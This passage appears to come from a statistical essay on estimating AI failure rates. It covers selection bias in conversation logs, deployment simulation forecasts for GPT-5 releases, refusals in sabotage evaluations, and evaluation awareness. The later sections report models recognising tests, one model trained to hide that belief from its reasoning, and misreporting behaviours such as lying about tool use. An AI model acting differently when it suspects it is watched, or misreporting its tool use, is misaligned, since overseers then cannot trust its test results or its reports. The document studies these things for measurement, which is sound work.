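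A failure rate chosen because it is the lowest of several can understate the true rate. Suppose a laboratory tests ten versions of a chatbot on 1,000 random prompts each, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. The lowest observed rate will be about 1.3% on average. The laboratory can get an unbiased estimate by testing the version with the lowest rate on a new random sample. If it instead publishes all ten results, an analyst can fit them together in a multilevel model, which would pull the lowest rate back towards the others.

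## How well do conversation logs predict failure rates after release?

A deployment log seems a better basis for a failure rate than a set of difficult prompts, because nobody picks the logged conversations for the model's failures. But a log rarely covers everyone. Some users refuse to let the developer analyse their conversations, and the developer may leave out business customers or conversations with attached files. The log is then a non-probability sample, and Pfeffermann and Sverchkov note in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art* that no selection probabilities exist for such samples. An evaluator can draw at random from the log and weight the results correctly, but the resulting estimate applies only to the conversations in the log.

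### Estimating the missing weights

Survey statisticians treat the unknown probabilities as something to estimate. A conversation's propensity score is its chance of entering the log, given its recorded characteristics and its outcome. Chen, Li and Wu gave conditions for estimating these scores in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018), and Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, examines how plausible they are:

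| Assumption | What it means for a log |
|---|---|
| Selection is ignorable given the recorded variables | Among conversations with the same recorded characteristics, failures are as likely to be in the log as successes |
| Every unit is reachable | Every conversation had some chance of entering the log |
| Units enter independently | One conversation's presence does not affect another's |
| A reference sample exists | A random sample of all traffic records the same characteristics, though not the outcomes |

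The analyst needs the reference sample because the log contains no information about conversations outside it. Chen, Li and Wu repeat a complaint that "ignorable" is an unfortunate word here, because the analyst still has to adjust for the recorded variables.

Suppose that in the running example users share 20% of the flagged conversations and 60% of the unflagged ones. The log then contains 200 flagged and 59,400 unflagged conversations. If failures and successes within each group are equally likely to be shared, about 99 of these 59,600 conversations are failures, a rate of 0.167% instead of the true 0.299%. To correct the estimate, the evaluator needs to know what share of all traffic the classifier flags, which is 1% here. She could learn this by running the classifier on a random sample of all conversations and keeping only the count. She can then estimate propensities of 0.2 and 0.6,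 and weighting each logged conversation by the inverse of its propensity gives 0.299%.

With many recorded variables, the evaluator would fit a model for the propensity π, such as a logistic regression. If she had the variables for every conversation, each one in the log would contribute log π to the log-likelihood, and each one outside it log(1 − π). Chen, Li and Wu rearrange this sum so that the reference sample can stand in for the population:

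Pseudo-log-likelihood = sum over the log of log(π/(1 − π)) + sum over the reference sample of *d* × log(1 − π)

Here *d* is a reference unit's sampling weight. Wu warns that an earlier method, which pools the two samples and fits a regression to predict which one each unit came from, gives inconsistent estimates unless the non-probability sample is a simple random sample.

The evaluator could instead fit a model of the outcomes to the log and use it to predict the outcomes in the reference sample. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. With *m* for the predicted outcome:

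Doubly robust estimate = (weighted mean of *m* over the reference sample) + (weighted mean of *y* − *m* over the log, with weights 1/π)

This is the difference estimator with estimated probabilities instead of known ones. According to *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), it is consistent if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct, even if the analyst doesn't know which.

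Having two models helps when one has the wrong formula, but not when selection depends on the outcome itself. Suppose users are reluctant to share conversations that went badly, so they share 10% of the flagged failures and 22.5% of the other flagged conversations. The log still contains 200 flagged conversations, but only 20 of them are failures instead of 40. Weighting, prediction and the doubly robust estimator all give 0.199%, because neither model accounts for users sharing failures less often. Wu notes that the data in the sample cannot test for this kind of selection. He suggests an indirect check with another variable that resembles the outcome and appears in both samples. If its relation to the recorded characteristics differs sharply between the samples, the ignorability assumption is doubtful.

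The requirement that every conversation have some chance of inclusion often fails too. Wu distinguishes two cases. If a log covers only a random subset of the developer's servers, every conversation had some chance of inclusion before the subset was chosen, so the methods remain valid. If the log excludes all business customers, their conversations had no chance of inclusion. There is no simple fix for this, and the estimate then describes a smaller population than the one the evaluator meant to study.

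Independence also fails in most logs, because one privacy setting usually covers all of a user's conversations. Wu considers this the least serious problem, since the propensity estimates remain valid and only lose some precision. The evaluator still has to allow for it when calculating the margin of error.

### How a small correlation defeats a large log

A log may contain millions of conversations, and it is natural to hope that so much data will outweigh some imbalance in who shared them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that shows when it will. Let *R* be 1 for units in the sample and 0 for the rest, *f* the share of the population in the sample, and σ the standard deviation of the outcome *y* in the population. Then for an unweighted average:

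Sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Meng calls ρ, the correlation between *R* and *y* across the population, the data defect correlation. The formula resembles the earlier one for bias, but it uses which units entered the sample instead of their probabilities of entering it. It is therefore exact for any single sample, however that sample was selected, provided the recorded outcomes are correct.

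For the original sample of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, *f* is 0.01, σ is 0.0546 and the expected error without weights is 0.0975. The correlation is therefore 0.0975/(9.95 × 0.0546), or about 0.18. Meng translates this into an effective sample size that, unlike Kish's, also counts bias:

Effective sample size ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²)

This gives an effective sample size of about 0.3. Grading 1,000 conversations and ignoring the weights is therefore less accurate than grading one randomly chosen conversation, with a typical error of 9.75 percentage points instead of 5.5. Guessing a failure rate of zero without grading any conversations would have given an error of 0.3 points.

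The log of 59,600 shared conversations has an effective sample size of only about 1,700, even though its unweighted rate of 0.167% implies a correlation of just −0.03, which most researchers would call negligible. If the evaluator graded every conversation in the log, her 95% interval would run from about 0.13% to 0.20% and exclude the true rate of 0.299%.

More traffic would not make the estimate more accurate. If the population grew to 10 million conversations and users shared them in the same proportions, the log would contain nearly 6 million, but the correlation and the effective sample size would stay the same. The interval would still shrink to between 0.163% and 0.170%. Meng warns that more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate in this way.

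Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, is about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 400. Weighting can reduce the correlation, but he doubts that estimated weights will ever bring it close to the level that random sampling achieves in a large population.

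A large log can still be the better choice. Meng compares a record covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% of it that gets a 60% response rate. The record gives the smaller error unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the record covers only half the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times. A developer would face this choice if it could either use the conversations that users already share or ask a small random sample of users for permission to use theirs.

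Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample, because *R* is 1 for every unit in it. Pollsters learn ρ after the election by comparing their estimates with the result. Meng proposes using the values from one election as prior information for the next. A developer can do something similar with its forecasts after it releases a model, but only for the traffic it is allowed to examine.

### A scam rate that nobody could check

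Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe what happens when weights have to carry most of the burden. Meta wanted to know how common scams were among more than a million accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of them, but these came from a review queue that over-represented flagged content. The unweighted scam rate was 31.9%. After weighting by estimated propensities, it was 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality while preserving their relative sizes.)

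The direction of the correction is surely right, but its size is uncertain. The labelled accounts were concentrated in a small part of the range of recorded characteristics, so the weights varied too much to pass the team's check on effective sample size. Darmon and colleagues call 3.0% the best available figure but "not ground truth". They also tried prediction-powered inference with one of three cheaper labelling methods and got 10.7%. That estimate is valid only if the labelled accounts represent the whole population, which they clearly did not.

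The team sensibly rejected all three labelling methods. The one behind the 10.7% figure had agreed well with the experts on the unweighted sample, but after weighting, the three methods caught only 17% to 32% of scams. Rejecting them left the scam rate unsettled. A random sample of 1,000 accounts would contain about 30 scams if the rate were 3.0% and about 107 if it were 10.7%, so a small fraction of the 42,000 expert reviews could have distinguished between the two rates.

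### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare failure rates forecast from conversation logs with rates observed after release. It tested deployment simulation at OpenAI on four releases of the GPT-5 series. The researchers drew user messages uniformly at random from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real replies from the new model.

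The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which they measured between 7 and 21 days after release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Because the sampling was uniform, failure rates for the log could be estimated without weights. The log contained only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex and conversations with file attachments. The rates after release came from the same restricted traffic. The comparison therefore tests whether earlier conversations in this traffic predict failure rates in later ones. It provides no evidence about users who opted out, whose failure rates could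 be higher or lower.

The same grader was also used for both the forecasts and the rates measured after release, so its mistakes can make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose it wrongly marks 10 harmless replies in every 100,000 as failures. If the forecast of real failures is 2 per 100,000 and the true rate after release is 8, the measured rates will be about 12 and 18, and a fourfold error will look like a 1.5-fold one. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but many of the observed rates were below 20 per 100,000, where even a few false alarms matter.

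### A rival forecast from difficult prompts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses the previous model's failure rates unchanged. The other uses Challenging Prompts, which are production prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI later warned in its GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

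This is informative selection in an extreme form. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of the Challenging Prompts about sexual content, about 60 times the rate in production. For violence the test rate was 16.9%, more than 1,200 times the production rate. Weighting cannot correct this, because the selection gave most ordinary prompts no chance of inclusion. The researchers instead modelled how the rate on the selected prompts had been related to the production rate in the past. For each category they fitted a line to three earlier models:

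log(production rate) = α × log(rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the formula. If selection always inflated a category's rate by the same factor, α would be 1 and β would remove the inflation. The correction can also account for a factor that changes steadily with the test rate. But it assumes that the relation will hold for the next model, and they estimate its two coefficients from three points.

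The published rates show that the formula's forecasts can be badly wrong. For sexual content, the earlier models that did worse on the Challenging Prompts did better in production, so the fitted α is about −1. When GPT-5.4's test rate rose from 3.9% to 6.7%, the formula forecast that the production rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 produced no unsafe replies on the Challenging Prompts, so the formula forecast a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4.

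These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Observed after release | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Challenging Prompts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
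| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The dashes mark categories for which OpenAI had no Challenging Prompts. The simulation did better than the adjusted Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories with all three forecasts.

### How often the forecasts were right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across the 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were a factor of roughly 15. The correlation is high partly because the rates span a wide range, with common failures hundreds of times as frequent as rare ones. Changes in the rates from one model to the next are harder to forecast.

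For nine categories and three releases, the researchers could check whether each method predicted the direction of the change:

| Change in the production rate | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Williams and colleagues emphasize the top row because large changes matter most for a release decision. However, a developer does not know before release which rates will change a lot, so it cannot tell which row a forecast belongs to. In the top row, three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts were ties in one category, extremism, where the prompts never produced an unsafe reply from any model. Without that category, the simulation gets 9 of 10 large changes right and the Challenging Prompts get 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but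 the number of cases is small.

The main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than the previous model's rates would. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts and averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation scored better in 11 of them, but its average was slightly worse. A few common failures strongly affected that average. The simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and on calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. It correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, and this offset almost all of its deficit on fabricated facts.

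Predicting that each failure rate will stay the same works well when most rates barely change. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than this forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer could probably do better by combining the two forecasts, moving away from the previous rate only when the simulation shows a clear difference.

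The statistical tests also changed as the researchers revised the forecasts and corrected mistakes:

| Stage | *p*-value against the previous rate | *p*-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised after release, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Analysis corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The revision in the second row made the simulation more realistic. The researchers later found a mistake in the fit for the Challenging Prompts, and found that they had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation, and the researchers deserve credit for correcting them. But they acknowledge that the final comparison with the Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, even though its *p*-value is below 0.05. The forecasts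 that OpenAI had before release did not significantly outperform either alternative.

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, and an audit of the traffic after release found none. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence that it can is a retrospective test in which the automated audit found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared.

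### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking was also the largest failure of the GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the causes of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. This splits the error into two factors:

Forecast / observed rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / observed rate)

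The first factor holds the model and the simulated environment fixed, so it measures the effect of using conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. In the second factor, the conversations come from the right deployment, so any difference is due to the simulation. The two factors can offset each other. For example, if old conversations make a failure 1.5 times as common as it should be and the simulation makes it half as common, the forecast is only 25% too low.

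The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The choice of conversations can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves users. They have since fixed this mismatch.

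This result is a problem for the theory of selection, because propensity scores and weights can correct the mix of conversations but not replies that the model would not have given in real use. Meng's identity also assumes that the outcomes are correct. An evaluator who had weighted the old conversations perfectly would still have missed the rise in calculator hacking.

Using old conversations adds only a small error when successive models have similar features. The researchers warn that this is not evidence about a release that adds a major new ability, which could lead to kinds of conversation that no earlier log contains. Failure rates also drifted while a single model was in use. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of the variation. Using only the most recent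 conversations might reduce the error. The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it cannot capture how users adapt to a new model over several turns, though early experiments with more turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model works as an agent, because its next step may depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' results. When a model was given pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic imitation. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model had the original session,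 a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

OpenAI later reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its model Sol. The ratio between two models' rates is easier to estimate accurately than either rate, because an error in the simulated environment that multiplies both rates by the same factor cancels out in the ratio.

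### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. They may have avoided sensitive subjects, and they were using much older models.

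Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for an old, voluntary sample, but too weak to support a close comparison between two models. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misalignment. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

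*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports less favourable results for a slightly different set of models. The correlation between WildChat forecasts and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. In six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This figure is an average of ratios, which can depend on a few extreme values, but the forecasts for these categories were also significantly worse on the likelihood-based score.

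They also had a GPT-5.4 grader rank 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Without production rates from the other companies, this agreement doesn't show that either ranking predicts behaviour after release. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings might mainly reflect common, minor failures.

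The researchers used the WildChat conversations unweighted, so weighting them might improve the predictions. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. If OpenAI published how common different conversation lengths and topics are in its current traffic, outsiders could weight WildChat to match without seeing anyone's conversations. But weighting would barely improve predictions for the agentic categories, because WildChat contains almost no long sessions with tools.

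## What if the model's own behaviour affects what is observed?

The model under test can also affect which outcomes an analyst sees. If it refuses a question or runs out of time, the outcome is missing, and the analyst can use Rubin's conditions to decide whether to ignore the missing data. If it behaves differently in a test than in real use, no outcomes are missing, but the recorded ones are wrong for estimating how often it fails in real use.

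### Questions that go unanswered

Exam candidates also leave questions unanswered. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, applied Rubin's conditions to the common reasons for this. They considered Bayesian and direct-likelihood estimates of ability under item response theory, which adaptive benchmarks also use. The conditions lead to the following answers:

| Why answers are missing | Can the analyst ignore it? | Reason |
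|---|---|---|
| Candidates get different test forms at random | Yes | Only chance determines which questions each candidate sees |
| Candidates get forms that suit their age or level | Yes, if the model includes age or level | Nothing else determines the form |
| An adaptive test picks each question | Yes | The choice depends only on recorded answers |
| Time runs out | Sometimes | Speed may be related to ability |
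| Candidates skip questions | Usually not | They tend to skip those they would get wrong |
| Candidates choose which questions to answer | Usually not | They tend to choose those they would get right |

When candidates skip or choose questions, they rely on their sense of whether they know the answer. The examiner has no record of that sense, so the chance that an answer is missing depends on whether it would have been correct, even among candidates of equal ability.

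A time limit is less clear-cut. Suppose a candidate works through the questions in order and runs out of time after 70 of 100. If her speed is unrelated to how she would have answered the other 30 once her ability is known, the 70 answers still give a valid likelihood for her ability. But if slow candidates are also weaker on average, the number of questions she reached is evidence about her ability. Rubin's requirement of independent priors then fails, and a Bayesian should include speed in the model.

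AI evaluators often set a separate limit for each question, such as a fixed number of tokens. A model is most likely to reach the limit on questions that are hard for it. Dropping unfinished answers therefore raises its score, just as dropping skipped questions does.

### Accuracy on attempted questions

Suppose a model attempts 700 of 1,000 questions and declines the other 300. It gets 630 right, so its accuracy on attempted questions is 90%. If it had to answer the other 300, it would get 90 of them right, and its accuracy on all the questions would be 72%. The earlier formula for the bias of an unweighted average gives the same gap, with attempting a question in place of selection:

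Bias = Cov(attempted, right) / share attempted = (0.63 − 0.70 × 0.72) / 0.70 = 0.18

An evaluator who sees only the 700 answers cannot calculate this covariance. She knows only that the accuracy on all the questions is between 63% and 93%.

The right figure depends on the estimand. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the 90% figure. The user gets a correct answer to 63% of questions, and 72% is closer to measuring the model's knowledge. Comparing models only on the questions they attempt can mislead. A second model that attempts everything and gets 750 right is only 75% accurate, but it gives 120 more correct answers than the first model and 180 more wrong ones.

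An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions should count a refusal as an observed, safe outcome. If she instead wants to know whether the chatbot could give such instructions, a refusal leaves the outcome unobserved, and counting it as inability would underestimate the danger from someone who finds a way around the refusal.

Unlike an examiner, an AI evaluator can often collect the missing answers later. She could draw 60 of the 300 declined questions at random and instruct the model to guess. If it gets 18 right, its estimated accuracy on all 1,000 questions is 63% + 0.30 × 30% = 72%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This is ordinary design-based estimation, but it fails if the model keeps refusing or if the instruction changes how well it answers.

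### Agents that never reach the test

An agent may have to complete one step before it can fail at the next. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times to see whether it leaks customer data. The agent opens the customer database in 40 runs and leaks data in 4 of them. The leak rate is 4% of all runs but 10% of the runs in which a leak was possible. If a later version opens the database in 90 runs and still leaks data in 10% of them, that makes about 9 leaks. The 4% is a fair estimate of the tested version's leak rate, but it would be a poor forecast for a more capable version that opens the database more often.

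The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, met a similar problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's tool calls. When the assistant refused or said it suspected a test, the other model could rewind the conversation and try a different approach, so one test could contain several branches.

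Suppose an assistant refuses in the first two branches of a test and cooperates in the third and last. The refusal rate is 0% in the last branch, 67% averaged over all branches, and 100% if a refusal in any branch counts as a refusal for the whole test. Souly and colleagues report all three kinds of figure separately, which is sensible because the last-branch rate partly measures how good the other model is at finding an approach that works.

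One evaluation of four models found no confirmed sabotage by any of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. Nobody can observe how a model would have carried out a task that it refused. The refused tasks are probably the ones it objected to most, so the absence of sabotage in the accepted tasks may not extend to them. This would matter if the developer later trained the model to refuse less.

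### Measuring only the correct answers

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the bias from this kind of selection in a case where they could also observe the outcomes it would have hidden. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Some published analyses apply such tests only to questions the model originally answered correctly.

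The researchers used arithmetic problems with several intermediate values. They changed one value, gave the model the altered problem as a new task, and checked its answer against the recalculated one. Because a program could compute the right answer to every altered problem, they could score the model even where its original answer had been wrong. These are the results for the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems:

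| Original answer | Right on the altered problem | Wrong on the altered problem | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 299 | 216 | 58.1% |
| Incorrect | 208 | 277 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 50.7% |

Restricting the test to correct original answers therefore raises the faithfulness score by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan tried to remove this bias by weighting each correctly answered problem by the inverse of its chance of a correct original answer. They estimated that chance from the number of operations they could edit in the problem. The weighted score was 0.564, compared with 0.507 for all problems, so weighting removed only 23% of the gap. Estimating a separate chance for each number of operations gave a score of 0.555 and removed 34%.

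Weighting did so little because selection was still informative among problems with the same number of operations. With five operations, for example, the score was 49.6% for correctly answered problems and 42.6% for all five-operation problems. The weights would still pass most checks, since their effective sample size by Kish's formula was 472 out of 515.

The gap was positive for all four models in the main comparison, but for two of them it was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers counted missing or unreadable answers as failures. When they dropped those answers instead, the gaps shrank by at most 0.8 points. All these results are for arithmetic, so the size of the bias may be quite different for questions in ordinary language, where researchers usually cannot compute the right answer to an altered problem.

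A small follow-up experiment shows how selection can hide the worst cases. The researchers told deepseek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong. It did so in all 12 cases, so all 12 answers were wrong. In one case, its written reasoning reached the correct value before it gave the stated one. An analysis limited to correct answers would have excluded all 12 cases.

### When the test changes the outcome

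Design-based estimation assumes that sampling a unit does not change its outcome. This holds in the running example because the evaluator graded conversations that had already taken place. It may fail if she instead sends prompts to a model and records new replies.

Write *y*_test for the outcome of a prompt in a test and *y*_use for its outcome in real use. With a random sample of prompts and correct weights:

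Average estimate = population mean of *y*_test

Error = population mean of *y*_test − population mean of *y*_use

The error does not depend on the sample size or the weights. Even a perfect random sample of next month's prompts would show only how often the AI model fails in tests. A model-based analyst has the same problem because she fits her statistical model to the test outcomes.

The two outcomes can differ for mundane reasons, such as the software mismatch that caused some of the largest errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation. They can also differ because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is in a test. If that is the only cause, and believing it is in a test changes the model's failure rate by the same amount for every prompt, then:

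Error = (share of tests it takes for tests − share of real interactions it takes for tests) × (failure rate when it believes it is in a test − failure rate when it does not)

The error is zero if the model cannot tell tests from real use, or if it can but behaves the same way in both. Showing that a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to show that its test results are wrong.

### How well models recognise tests

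Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.38% of production conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

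Suppose that the true failure rate in real use is 0.299%, and that the model fails half as often when it believes it is being tested. If it believed this in 98.9% of tests and 5.38% of real conversations, a perfect random sample would give an estimate of about 0.155% on average. The example probably overstates how often the model recognises tests, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question while it is working.

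*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. These scores are lower than the roughly 0.97 that corresponds to the rates Williams and colleagues found, but the two studies used different tests and different real conversations.

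Some of this apparent recognition comes from the data. All the judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a real conversation explained 11% of the variance in the scores, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. Question wording also mattered, since a fixed set of questions could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

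The UK case study separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. When the simulated environment contained ordinary coding tasks taken from the institute's own use of Claude Code, the models could hardly distinguish it from real use. The best model identified the simulation in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests fairly easily, so the remaining clues were probably in the tasks.

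Souly and colleagues point out that such recognition need not invalidate a test. If a real request to weaken a safety measure would look equally suspicious, the model would suspect a test in real use too, so the two shares in the formula above would be equal and the error would be zero. This argument holds only if the tests contain the same mix of tasks as real use, which is rarely true of sabotage tests.

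Deployment simulation reuses real conversations, which avoids many of the clues that a model is being tested. On three measures, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in the simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

### What models say about being tested

Most developers measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's responses in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of production conversations. A separate copy of the model identified nearly all those tests when asked, so counting remarks greatly underestimates the model's ability to recognise tests.

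The rate of such remarks can even fall while recognition improves. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an example from the UK institute's tests of two Claude models:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

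An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that Opus 4.6 was less aware of tests. But the top row isn't conclusive either, since asking the model afterwards may prompt a suspicion it did not have while working.

Researchers have looked for awareness of being tested in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. However, the signal was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test in its response to a given prompt, with correlations below 0.19. Either the models recognise many tests without saying so, or the signal measures something else.

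*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* supports the second explanation. It varied prompt format separately from prompt source and found that such signals respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and do not carry over to free-form prompts. A signal that detects multiple-choice questions will separate most benchmarks from most conversations, whether or not the model has any internal representation of being tested.

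To check detectors that read a model's internal activity, researchers need to know when the model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to leave any such belief out of its reasoning. None of the three kinds of internal detector they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's activity before it appeared. The model added the sign on nearly all MMLU questions but on only 5% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, so the training may have tied the sign mainly to exam-style questions.

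### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Models often behave more safely in responses where they mention a test, but this difference can appear even when the mention has no effect on behaviour. Suppose half of the requests in a test are blatantly harmful and half are subtle. The model refuses 90% of the blatant requests and mentions a test in 50% of its responses to them. For the subtle requests, the figures are 50% and 10%. If mentioning a test has no effect on refusal within either kind of request, the model will still refuse 83% of requests when it mentions a test and 64% when it does not, because most of the mentions come from blatant requests.

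Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested avoid this problem. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers steered the model QwQ by adding a vector to its internal activity. This could reduce the rate at which it voiced awareness on HarmBench from 22.9% to zero, or raise it to 54.7%. Its behaviour also shifted, but Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and even the direction of the shift varied between models. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic suppressed features related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

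Steering can affect a model's behaviour directly, as well as through its beliefs about being tested. A vector that reduces suspicion might weaken refusals whatever the model believes, so worse behaviour under steering doesn't establish that the model had behaved well partly because it thought it was in a test.

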